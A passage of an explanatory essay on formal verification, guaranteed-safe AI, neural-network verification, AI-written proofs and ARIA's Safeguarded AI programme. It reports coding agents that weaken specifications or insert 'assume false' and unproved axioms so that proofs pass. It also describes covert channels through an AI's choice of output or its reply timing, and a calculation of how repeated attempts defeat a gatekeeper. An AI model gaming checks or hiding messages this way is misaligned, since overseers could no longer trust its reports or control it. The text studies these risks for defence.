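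Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro also co-wrote the 2024 paper. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they had made the much stronger claim that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people in almost any field.

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan relies on proof-carrying code, an idea from the computer scientist George Necula. A program comes with a proof that it meets its specification, and a computer checks the proof before running the program. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is easy. One proof checker has only 300 lines of Python. An untrusted AI could therefore write both the program and the proof, as long as it did not write the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful chips to run only code that comes with such a proof, and they would impose similar conditions on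 drones, chip factories and machines that make DNA.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only a proof is enough, starting from a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. He proved that any statement true in every possible model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because computers have a finite number of states, they reason, a safety property that has no proof must be possible to violate, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find a way to do so.

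This is correct for an exactly described finite machine, since a proof could in principle list every state the machine can reach. But a system can be safe even if nobody has found a proof, or ever could in practice. A machine with only 300 bits of memory has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that if programs can run forever, no gatekeeper using a set of rules with checkable evidence can approve every safe program without approving any unsafe one. For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and perform a forbidden action if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which is unproven, is that no such number exists. The program is safe exactly if the conjecture is true, so approving it with certainty would require proving the conjecture.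 A time limit on programs makes their safety decidable, but a checker that is always right must take nearly the whole limit on some programs, so checking them can be almost as slow as running them.

A gatekeeper does not have to judge every program correctly. Pérez-Acle shows that it can work from a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. The list can leave out programs such as the Goldbach search, even if they are harmless. Rust's designers made the same choice for their compiler.

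Whether proof is the "only path" also depends on what one demands. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that infrastructure could in theory be safe without anybody checking a proof, but they argue that people would then have to rely on evidence that a hostile AI could fake. This is a good reason to prefer proofs where they are available. It does not show that they are available for the dangers that matter most.

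### Objections from Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds

Ammann's post answers two critics in particular. Andrew Dickson had written an essay on the limits of formal verification in AI safety. Zac Hatfield-Dodds had given a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification but thinks some of its advocates claim too much. He maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool for the kind of random testing that AWS uses on ShardStore.

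Dickson's basic objection is that proofs concern models, and every model simplifies the world. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had verified that bugs in the code would not make its software fail, but the verification did not cover the physical landing or a defective transistor in the computer.

Ammann replies that a model can be imprecise without being wrong. The grid's world model predicts a range that includes the town's demand, rather than the exact figure. A model that allows for everything the world might do, and perhaps more, is a sound overapproximation, and proofs based on it carry over to the world. Such a model also doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions. Dickson considers that data unobtainable for most AI threats.

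The reply is correct in principle, but widening the range leaves the AI fewer acceptable settings. Engineers who worry that 90 to 110 MW is too narrow could widen it to 80 to 120 MW, but then the only acceptable setting would be exactly 80 MW. With any wider range centred on 100 MW, the verifier would reject every setting. A cautious model therefore produces too many false alarms, just as a cautious bug finder does. Nobody can prove that a range includes everything that might happen, so engineers can only test it against experience.

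Ammann's own example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation that used three extra springs to imitate the soft rubber of the bat. The robot could beat most human players. But the simulation had no certified limit on its error, so the example shows only that a simplified model can be useful, which is less than a safety guarantee requires. Yu (2026) likewise warns in *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions alone don't establish safety, because errors in measurement, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions.

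*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research area but says they "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) gives a more hopeful view, pointing to learned models whose error researchers can measure. The UK's Safeguarded AI programme, which builds on the 2024 proposal, has funded work on a language for writing world models.

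Another objection is that nobody can write down what "harm" means. Dalrymple and colleagues accept much of this. Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a very detailed model of the world, and people would still disagree about borderline cases. A simpler definition of harm may work in normal situations but fail when a capable AI optimises to satisfy it.

Ammann responds by narrowing the proposal's scope to fields that science understands well and that are not chaotic, such as electrical grids and supply chains. In those fields, engineers can specify which states are acceptable. The proposal isn't meant for chatbots, or for capturing human preferences in general.

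The dispute about DNA shows how much this narrowing can change a promise. Tegmark and Omohundro had written that an AI for biochemical design would produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds objected that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists don't know what all human DNA does. In a comment under Ammann's post, Omohundro answered that he and Tegmark had never proposed judging automatically which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else.

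That guarantee is useful and probably achievable, but it is closer to Amazon's refund policy than to a proof of safety. The proof would ensure that the machine follows the list, and the board would still judge what is harmful.

Ammann defends a more ambitious version. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to show that none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell. This check would also block some helpful gene therapies, as expected of a cautious check. But a sequence that encodes a toxin could be dangerous without infecting anyone, so the check would need further rules. Ammann acknowledges that the complete system is beyond current abilities.

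Hatfield-Dodds also argues that the framework has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", since its supporters must now convince him that the world model matches the world and the verification is sound. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit, so outsiders can examine them. Developers could also reuse a world model and a specification for many AI systems, which would spread the cost.

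Moving a difficulty is worthwhile if it ends up somewhere easier to check. This worked for seL4, whose specification is simpler than its code. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about chess, where the rules are much simpler than a strategy for playing well. A grid is also a favourable case, because engineers know the physics and can measure the rest. For an AI that advises a government, a model of the consequences might be harder to check than the advice.

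In a comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds noted that supporters restrict guaranteed-safe AI to closed, well-understood fields when they argue that it is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general when they argue that it is important. The replies don't resolve this tension. Ammann tries to connect the two arguments by suggesting that verified software and protected infrastructure would leave a hostile AI, or a person misusing one, with fewer ways to cause a catastrophe. This benefit is plausible, but it would make the world more resistant to dangerous AI without guaranteeing anything about the AI itself.

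Hatfield-Dodds added that run-time monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. This is too harsh, since the guarantee depends on the world model and the monitor checks whether that model still holds. But the objection shows that "guarantee" is too strong a word for what the proposal can deliver. Quinn Dougherty, a researcher who supports the approach, sees it as one imperfect layer of defence among several.

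### Why most proposals check outputs instead of the network

Hatfield-Dodds also thinks the weights of a modern neural network, the numbers it learns in training, are far too complicated to reason about. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that the guarantees don't concern large networks; the gatekeeper checks what the network produces. Research on proving properties of networks themselves suggests that checking the output is the right choice for now.

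Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the state of the art in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In a typical task, a tool tries to prove that a network will still classify an image correctly if every pixel changes slightly. The best tools pass bounds on the possible values from layer to layer, much as Astrée passes ranges through a program. Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive input and turn a negative one into zero. If the bounds allow a unit's input to be positive or negative, the tool may have to split the task into two cases. The networks in one well-known benchmark, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, have only 300 units, but these allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases. The tools rule out most of these combinations in groups.

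The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main part of the competition, or 94%, by finding either a proof or a counterexample. The competition also grew from 8 teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 13 ranked tools in 2026. But the organisers limit the time for each task, and researchers often simplify the networks to make them manageable. The largest network had 138 million parameters, and some of the tasks for it changed only a single pixel. The vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, had two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, while a language model with a few billion parameters is considered small.

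One set of tasks concerns power grids. Networks with up to 680,000 parameters predict how to run a grid, and the tools try to prove that small changes in demand never cause serious violations of line, generator and voltage limits. The competition's specification language could not express the sines and cosines in the physics, so the researchers built these equations into the network. The result is a small world model, which is imperfect like other world models because the changes in demand do not exactly match physical laws.

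Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this can make them less accurate. On one set of small images, two such networks classified 84% and 85% correctly, but a tool could prove that the classifications would survive tiny changes to the image for only 66% and 60%, respectively. When the permitted changes were four times as large, a similar pair of networks classified about 57% correctly, and the proofs covered only about 35%.

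The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required evidence. The runner-up gave no such answers, although its two developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers, so a result very close to a limit may not hold for the network in use.

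Even a flawless proof of this kind covers only small changes to one image. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves statements about a transformer's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input influence each other, but these statements also hold only near a particular input.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead tried to prove something about all inputs at once. They trained 151 tiny single-layer transformers to output the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to try them all. Doing so takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and shows that the networks are right 99.92% of the time on average.

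To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues worked out how the networks operate. A network gives larger numbers more weight, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and then copies the numbers with the most weight. They used this structure to show that correct answers on certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers, guarantee correct answers on more varied ones. Checking only the simple inputs takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than checking every input, and proves an average accuracy of at least 95%.

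Shorter proofs were much weaker. One that took about 2²¹ operations proved only 70% accuracy, and some others proved less than 0.001%. These proofs replace parts of the network with simpler approximations, each introducing a small error. In the real network the combined error stays small, but a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination unless somebody can explain why it never occurs. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation. The lack of one would be a serious obstacle for large models, where errors could build up over many layers.

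*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that researchers have since proved useful bounds for networks that solve somewhat harder mathematical tasks, but had to write the proofs by hand, which is the main obstacle to using the method on larger models.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose to avoid the problem by keeping neural networks out of the most powerful systems. AI would extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code could compete with machine learning at the tasks it does best. Checking outputs avoids this question because it leaves the network in place.

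It also leaves the AI free to choose among the outputs that pass. In the grid example, the verifier accepts any setting from 70 to 80 MW. If settings come in steps of 0.1 MW, the AI has 101 to choose from, enough to hide a message of more than six bits every five minutes. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the answer is the only acceptable one. If station A is cheaper than B and the specification asks for the lowest cost, the only acceptable answer is 80 MW. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. A commenter on the post pointed out that the AI might still send information through how long it takes to reply.

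## Machine-written proofs and the Safeguarded AI programme's change of aim (2025–2026)

Full proofs stayed rare largely because experts had to write them. The seL4 team spent eleven person-years on the proof of one small kernel, and weaker methods spread partly because they avoided this kind of work. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that AI will remove this obstacle. He expects that once language models write the proofs, it will be practical to verify much more software, and people will have more reason to do so because a proof could replace human review of AI-written code. If he is right, the main reason for weakening guarantees is disappearing.

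### How a model and a proof checker work together

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Suppose a person writes the first two lines of this program and asks a model for the rest:

```dafny
method Double(n: nat) returns (r: nat)
  ensures r == 2 * n
{
  r := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant i <= n && r == 2 * i
  {
    r := r + 2;
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification. The model adds the `invariant` line as part of the proof. It states a fact that must hold before and after every pass through the loop. The invariant holds at the start, when `r` and `i` are both 0. Each pass adds 2 to `r` and 1 to `i`, so it still holds. When the loop ends, `i` equals `n`, so `r` equals `2 * n`. Dafny checks these steps with an SMT solver, the kind of program that Amazon uses to analyse access policies.

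If the model had written only `i <= n` as the invariant, Dafny would have no information about `r` after the loop and would report that it cannot prove the `ensures` line. The model can read this message, add the missing fact and try again. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes a similar process for Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. After each failure, the agent receives the failed step and the statement it still has to prove, and it may try up to thirty times. It proved every lemma the researchers gave it, without help from a Coq expert.

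The model can make any number of mistakes, because the checker rejects faulty proofs. But the model can also pass the check by changing the problem. In Dafny, it can add the line `assume false`, which makes anything provable, or weaken the specification to `ensures true`, which every program meets. Researchers therefore stop the model from editing the specification and reject proofs that contain unproved assumptions.

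The checker also has to be right. Kleppmann considers it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past one, because checkers are small and themselves verified. However, de Moura (2026), who created the proof assistant Lean, reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in its checker. His team published two analyses of soundness bugs in August 2026. Lean now comes with four additional checkers. Claude wrote one of them and proved it consistent, under heavy supervision by a human expert. The consistency proof does not cover the compiler, so a user who wants more certainty can run all the checkers, and a false proof would then have to get past every one.

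### From single functions to whole projects

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, 2025) measured how often models could write code together with a proof that it met a specification. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verifier for Rust. In one task, the model has to write a function that adds two numbers, each given as a list of zeros and ones. The specification requires the result to contain only zeros and ones and to have the right value. The models saw no English description of the tasks and usually had five attempts at each, with the checker's error messages after every attempt.

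| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% | 82% |
| Rust (Verus) | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 18% | 27% |

The results of 82%, 44% and 27% count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it, so a user with one model would have done worse. Dafny's solver fills in many proof steps automatically, whereas in Lean the model has to supply more of them. In Rust, the model also has to prove that numbers never become too large for fixed-size integers. Typical solutions were under 100 lines.

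Proving existing code correct was easier. On DafnyBench, a set of 782 finished programs that lack only hints such as the `invariant` line, the best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 96% in 2025. The 96% again combines several models, while the best single model reached 89%. *AxDafny* (2026) raised the single-model result to 92.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Results in Lean have changed more. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that coding agents without any special tools solved between 93 and 100 of 100 Lean tasks, depending on the model and its settings. The tasks come from real verification projects, but the agents were given the code and had to write only the proof, so the result isn't directly comparable with the 27%. The researchers did not test the other 400 tasks in the collection.

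Mathematics also indicates how far proof search has come. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. The post warns readers to test AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and nobody had yet done so systematically for this collection.

Whole software projects are harder than separate proofs. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) gave agents 43 projects with 2,705 specifications in total, and 90 minutes for each project. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, met 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects. *Vero* counts only complete projects as successes, because an unproved specification may conceal a bug. The unfinished parts typically depended on a few shared facts about the whole project that the agent had failed to discover. The agent also tried to cheat, and the graders rejected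 14% of its remaining specifications for that reason.

In five cases, agents replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one. The new code was correct, and the specifications did not require it to be fast, but a company might still be unhappy with it.

### An operating system kernel in 102 days

These tests used projects that researchers had selected and prepared for the purpose. M. Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich, computer scientists at MIT, used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel whose developers had not planned for verification. They report in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) that the work took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions. Even if both worked on nothing else, that is under seven person-months, compared with about 20 person-years for seL4. Both figures include building the general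 tools. The two kernels are similar in size, and xv6 has 6,657 lines of C and assembly.

The proof is 1.6 million lines long, or about 240 lines per line of the kernel, compared with about 23 per line of C in the original seL4 proof. The extra length matters less than it would have for seL4's team because agents maintain the proof and Rocq checks it.

In some ways the result covers more than seL4's original proof. It applies to the compiled program, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted, and it includes the boot code and several processor cores running at once. The main theorem describes what a user sees. If the user types `echo hello world`, the system can respond only with `hello world` or one of a list of error messages. Proving this required showing that memory, processes and the file system work correctly together, even if the power fails at any moment.

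But a kernel that froze before printing anything would also satisfy the theorem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not prove that programs keep making progress, or that one program cannot learn another's data. They ran the system to confirm that it does print something. They had to trust their model of the hardware, which includes the official mathematical description of RISC-V processors. That description contained an error that let one processor core accidentally restore access to memory after another had withdrawn it. Trying to prove the kernel correct exposed this error, along with 11 bugs in xv6 and its programs. The search program `grep`, for instance, silently stopped at any line of 1,023 bytes or more.

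The agents needed a lot of direction, and the prompts were about three times as long as the paper. When the researchers did not fully understand a problem themselves, an agent could spend days adding definitions and lemmas without getting closer to a proof. They threw that work away and started again with a more precise goal. Three parts of the project took three attempts each. Once, an agent changed the kernel's code and added an unproved axiom to get around a bug it had not recognised. Kaashoek and Zeldovich are experts in verified systems, so an ordinary software company could not expect the same result from the same subscriptions.

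The effort of repairing proofs after later changes may matter more than the effort of writing them. One change to seL4 took the team about a person-year of proof repairs. In xv6, any change to the source code rearranges the compiled program and breaks proofs throughout, but an agent repaired them within several hours each time. Repairs this fast remove much of what made full proof impractical for software that changes every day.

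### 123 libraries that do not crash

The largest project so far proved much less about each program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. One of the researchers was Dino Distefano, who co-founded the company that created Infer.

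Google already tested these libraries through its OSS-Fuzz service. A fuzz test is a short program that passes arbitrary data to a library, and OSS-Fuzz runs it repeatedly on different inputs to look for crashes. Claude proved that 239 of these test programs exit normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

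These proofs cover only the functions that the fuzz tests call, and a library that returned wrong answers without crashing would pass. They also apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, while most PCs and servers use x86 processors. The bug fixes help x86 users too, but the guarantee does not automatically carry over to an x86 version of the same library. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), from other researchers working on this problem, presents a proof by frontier models and human experts that covers a complete run of one x86 Linux program.

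Anthropic's project relied on a narrow property even though proofs had become easy to produce. The property was convenient because existing fuzz tests could be turned into specifications automatically, so nobody had to write down what each of the 123 libraries is supposed to do. Claude did prove something closer to full correctness for the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, but in that case a published standard already described the correct behaviour.

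### Proved programs that do the wrong thing

Even when proofs are cheap to produce, a project must still pay for the specification, which Jackson and Wing thought it often could not afford. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) find in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but evidence from other groups supports their finding.

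*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes the problem as a gap between what a user means and what a program does. Suppose a user asks a model to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The model might keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop every repeated number and return 1, 3, 4. Both are reasonable readings, and only the user knows which one they meant.

A formal specification removes the ambiguity but can still be wrong. One of Lahiri's examples concerns a program that should find the elements two lists have in common. A simplified version of its specification, with a program that meets it, looks like this:

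```dafny
method Common(a: seq<int>, b: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall x :: x in r ==> x in a && x in b
{
  r := [];
}
```

The specification requires only that every element of the result be in both lists. Dafny accepts the program, which always returns an empty list, because an empty list has no elements that could break this rule. Changing `==>` to `<==>` corrects the specification by also requiring the result to include every element that is in both lists. GPT-4 wrote the original specification, and expert reviewers rated it "strong".

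An automatic check found this mistake. It takes an example with a known answer, such as the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, whose common elements are 2 and 3. It then tests whether the specification accepts that answer and rejects altered versions of it. This specification also accepts the empty list, so it is too weak. The check works before anyone has written the program, but somebody has to supply correct examples, and the altered answers need to resemble mistakes that programmers or models make.

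Lahiri also describes TiCoder, which asks the user a few yes-or-no questions about unclear cases. It generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree and asks whether a given result is right. For a program that finds the common elements of two lists, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeated elements. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written programs they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%, though the study was small and used short benchmark problems. The answers also give the user a set of tests, which is much less than a full specification.

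Poor specifications are common even in benchmarks that researchers have checked. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of solved tasks, about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had been badly translated from another language. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) kept only 423 of the benchmark's Lean tasks for a new test. It left out the others because models had produced their specifications from ordinary language or Python code, or because some of the material had been collected automatically from GitHub. Ye and colleagues let agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to meet, which exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. Such proofs would not catch the mistake in `Common`, because a weak specification is easy to meet.

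Experts can make this kind of mistake in a real system too. Late in the xv6 project, the agents had proved a theorem that the file system survives crashes. But the theorem assumed the computer starts with a fresh copy of the original disk after every crash, so it established nothing about the user's files. Rocq accepted the proof because it was valid. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, which Kaashoek and Zeldovich had not read in full. They learned of the problem only when they asked whether all the parts of the project were finished. The final version of the theorem covers files that a user saves before a crash.

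Models can help to write specifications as well as proofs. In tests on hundreds of real bugs in Java projects, conditions that models wrote from descriptions in ordinary language caught one bug in eight. A person still has to decide whether such a condition expresses what they want, but that is usually easier than checking the code and far easier than reading 1.6 million lines of proof. For guaranteed-safe AI, people also have to judge the world model. A proof checker can confirm that a setting is safe if a town uses between 90 and 110 megawatts, but it cannot confirm that the town's use will stay in that range.

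Easy formalisation also has uses that don't involve a guarantee. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had an AI model translate one of the company's software toolkits into Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. Writing a formal model forces the writer to state assumptions, and some of these turn out to be false. This is an excellent way to find bugs, but as with Infer, nobody knows how many remain.

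### ARIA's original plan and its pivot

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has had to decide what these advances mean for guaranteed-safe AI. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, who was first author on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The original plan had three strands: building tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs, giving a non-profit organisation £18 million to develop AI systems that could use the tools, and applying the results to energy networks, clinical trials and similar fields. ARIA hoped that success in these fields would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

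In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand, shortly before applications for the £18 million were due to close. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary models would soon have many of the abilities he had planned to fund, and that he would probably not have selected any of the applicants. He suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration of the tools, to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

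ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of applications in physical systems, though it let existing projects finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives a more troubling reason for this decision: the plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA considers this assumption falsified. The plan had been to demonstrate a much less risky way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service, but a gatekeeper offers little protection against a dangerous model that anyone can download and run without one.

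Nora Ammann, who had defended guaranteed-safe AI against its critics in 2025, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. The programme's new thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million to the tools. It describes timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely and aims instead to make society more resilient. The tools should let large groups of AI agents produce verified software, hardware designs and scientific models. Cybersecurity comes first, partly because HACMS had shown that verified software can withstand skilled attackers, and partly because AI is making attackers more capable.

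ARIA accepted applications for the cybersecurity work until 1 July 2026. It sought some teams to build and verify critical components and others to attack them, much as DARPA had done. ARIA was already funding 22 projects on the underlying theory, including one at Oxford on certifying AI agents. One of the earlier application teams had interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

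### Dilution or redirection?

ARIA says it changed the programme's aim because AI progress had made a broader set of tools more useful than specialised AI systems. The change could also be seen as another case of a strong guarantee giving way to one that people will adopt.

That explanation fits the £18 million well. ARIA kept the money in the programme, and there is little point in paying for specialised models if general ones will soon do the same work. In 2026, Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified xv6 with a commercial coding agent, which supports this reasoning. ARIA also did not lower its ambitions for the theory. Ammann wants languages that can describe continuous, random and partly unknown behaviour, which a power grid's world model needs and a firewall mostly does not.

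Faster progress explains the other changes less well. Better AI should also make power grids and supply chains easier to model, which would have been a reason to keep working on them. ARIA cites the urgency of cybersecurity, which is a fair reason to choose it first. But the programme also gave up trying to change how society deploys powerful AI, because agreement looked unlikely and dangerous models were likely to be available anyway. That decision did shrink the programme's aim, for political reasons more than technical ones.

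ARIA may return to part of the original plan. The thesis still lists energy grids among the later applications, along with systems that combine an AI controller, a monitor and a verified backup. The programme ends in late 2027, which leaves little time for this work, and Ammann has not decided whether to invite another round of proposals.

Infer and TypeScript spread by accepting that they would miss some errors. ARIA still wants sound proofs but has narrowed what they cover, as Rust's designers did. Its new plan also keeps something like a gatekeeper, because a proof checker can screen the software an AI agent writes. But developers must choose to use the checker, and it checks only the agent's code.

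## What partial guarantees are worth once AI systems search for the gaps (2026)

ARIA put cybersecurity first partly because AI is making attackers more capable. More capable attackers also reduce the value of the weaker guarantees that have spread widely. A tool that removes nine out of ten errors greatly helps people who run into errors by chance, but it helps much less against an attacker who searches for the rest.

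### One calculation for three threats

A user or another program can trigger a flaw by accident. An outside attacker searches for flaws on purpose, perhaps with AI tools. An AI system can also work against the check meant to constrain it, for example if training rewards any output that gets past a gatekeeper, and some harmful outputs do. The system doesn't have to be hostile to do this. The coding agents that weakened specifications or added unproved assumptions did so because it got their proofs accepted.

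Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and an attacker has a 1% chance of finding each. If developers remove 90% of the flaws, the attacker still has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one of the remaining 100, and needs only one. Removing the same flaws would cut accidents by 90% if every flaw were equally likely to cause one.

| Flaws left | Accidents compared with the start | Attacker finds at least one (1% chance per flaw) | The same with better search (10% per flaw) |
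|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Adding searchers is one way to improve search. If ten people with the original skill work independently, the chance that at least one finds a given flaw is 9.6%.

Defenders can also add layers, which work best when each layer is already strong. If an attacker has a 1% chance of finding each flaw and each layer has 100 flaws, the chance of success falls from 63% with one layer to about 25% with three independent layers. But if better search raises the chance per flaw to 10%, the attacker gets through all three almost every time. With only one flaw in each layer, the same improvement in search would raise the attacker's chance of breaching all three from one in a million to one in a thousand.

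An AI system trying to get past a gatekeeper can make many attempts. Suppose the gatekeeper has only one flaw, and each output has a 1% chance of exploiting it. Over 1,000 outputs, the AI is nearly certain to succeed, and just as likely to as an attacker who makes one attempt on each of 1,000 such flaws. Removing 99.9% of the flaws therefore doesn't help unless something limits the number of attempts. If each failed attempt has a 5% chance of alerting somebody who shuts the system down, the AI's overall chance of success drops to 17%. With a 20% chance of an alert, it drops to 5%.

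The most doubtful assumption is that flaws are discovered, and layers fail, independently. Suppose one attacker in 100 has a tool that finds every flaw and the other 99 find nothing. A randomly chosen attacker still has a 1% chance of finding each flaw, but a program with 100 flaws is no easier to attack than a program with one. Dependence between layers usually helps the attacker. If there is a 10% chance that a single stolen password opens all three layers, the overall risk rises from 25% to 33%.

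Flaws also differ in how hard they are to find. A clean-up tends to remove the easy ones, so the 100 that remain might each have a 0.01% chance of discovery, which would reduce the attacker's chance of finding at least one from 63% to 1%. But if the clean-up relied on a soundy analyzer, attackers can use a list of the language features it ignores to decide where to look, which raises their chance of finding each flaw.

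### Thinning out errors and eliminating a class

Infer, random testing and AI code reviews remove many errors, but nobody knows how many remain. A sound method eliminates a whole class of errors from the code it covers, apart from any that come from its trusted base. The Rust compiler does this for memory errors in code without `unsafe`. In the table, removing many errors moves a program down a row or two, while eliminating a whole class can move it to the bottom row for that class.

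Eliminating one class of flaws, however, may only reduce the number of flaws in the program as a whole. If 700 of the 1,000 flaws are memory errors, roughly the share that Microsoft estimated for its own vulnerabilities, removing them all leaves 300 other flaws, and the attacker still has a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Eliminating a class of flaws is worth much more when the class includes everything an attacker could use to cross a particular boundary. In DARPA's helicopter, the seL4 proof ruled out the errors in the kernel's code that would have let the red team out of the Linux partition. Flaws in the rest of the software, however many there were, would not have let them out.

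### Has anyone found the last bug?

A software flaw that is unlikely to cause accidents in ordinary use can become dangerous once an attacker searches for it. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* reports that AI discovered every previously unknown vulnerability fixed in one release of the encryption library. Three of the vulnerabilities dated from 1998 to 2000, so they had escaped notice for about 25 years.

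Such searches have become cheap. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Anthropic ran its model Mythos about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. One run found a 27-year-old bug that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. That run cost under $50, but nobody could have predicted which run would succeed. Together, the thousand runs cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

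Mythos was also much better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at turning flaws into working attacks. Carlini and colleagues gave both models vulnerabilities in Firefox that Mozilla had already fixed. Opus 4.6 produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, and Mythos produced 181 when they repeated the experiment.

Mozilla used an early version of Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in a single Firefox release in April 2026. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defects are finite and that developers will soon be able to find them all. If so, thinning out flaws would eventually eliminate them. Mozilla says Mythos matched the best human researchers but found nothing they could not have found, which suggests that there is no hidden supply of flaws beyond human understanding. It concedes that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to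 follow. New code also brings new flaws, so developers would have to keep finding flaws faster than they add them.

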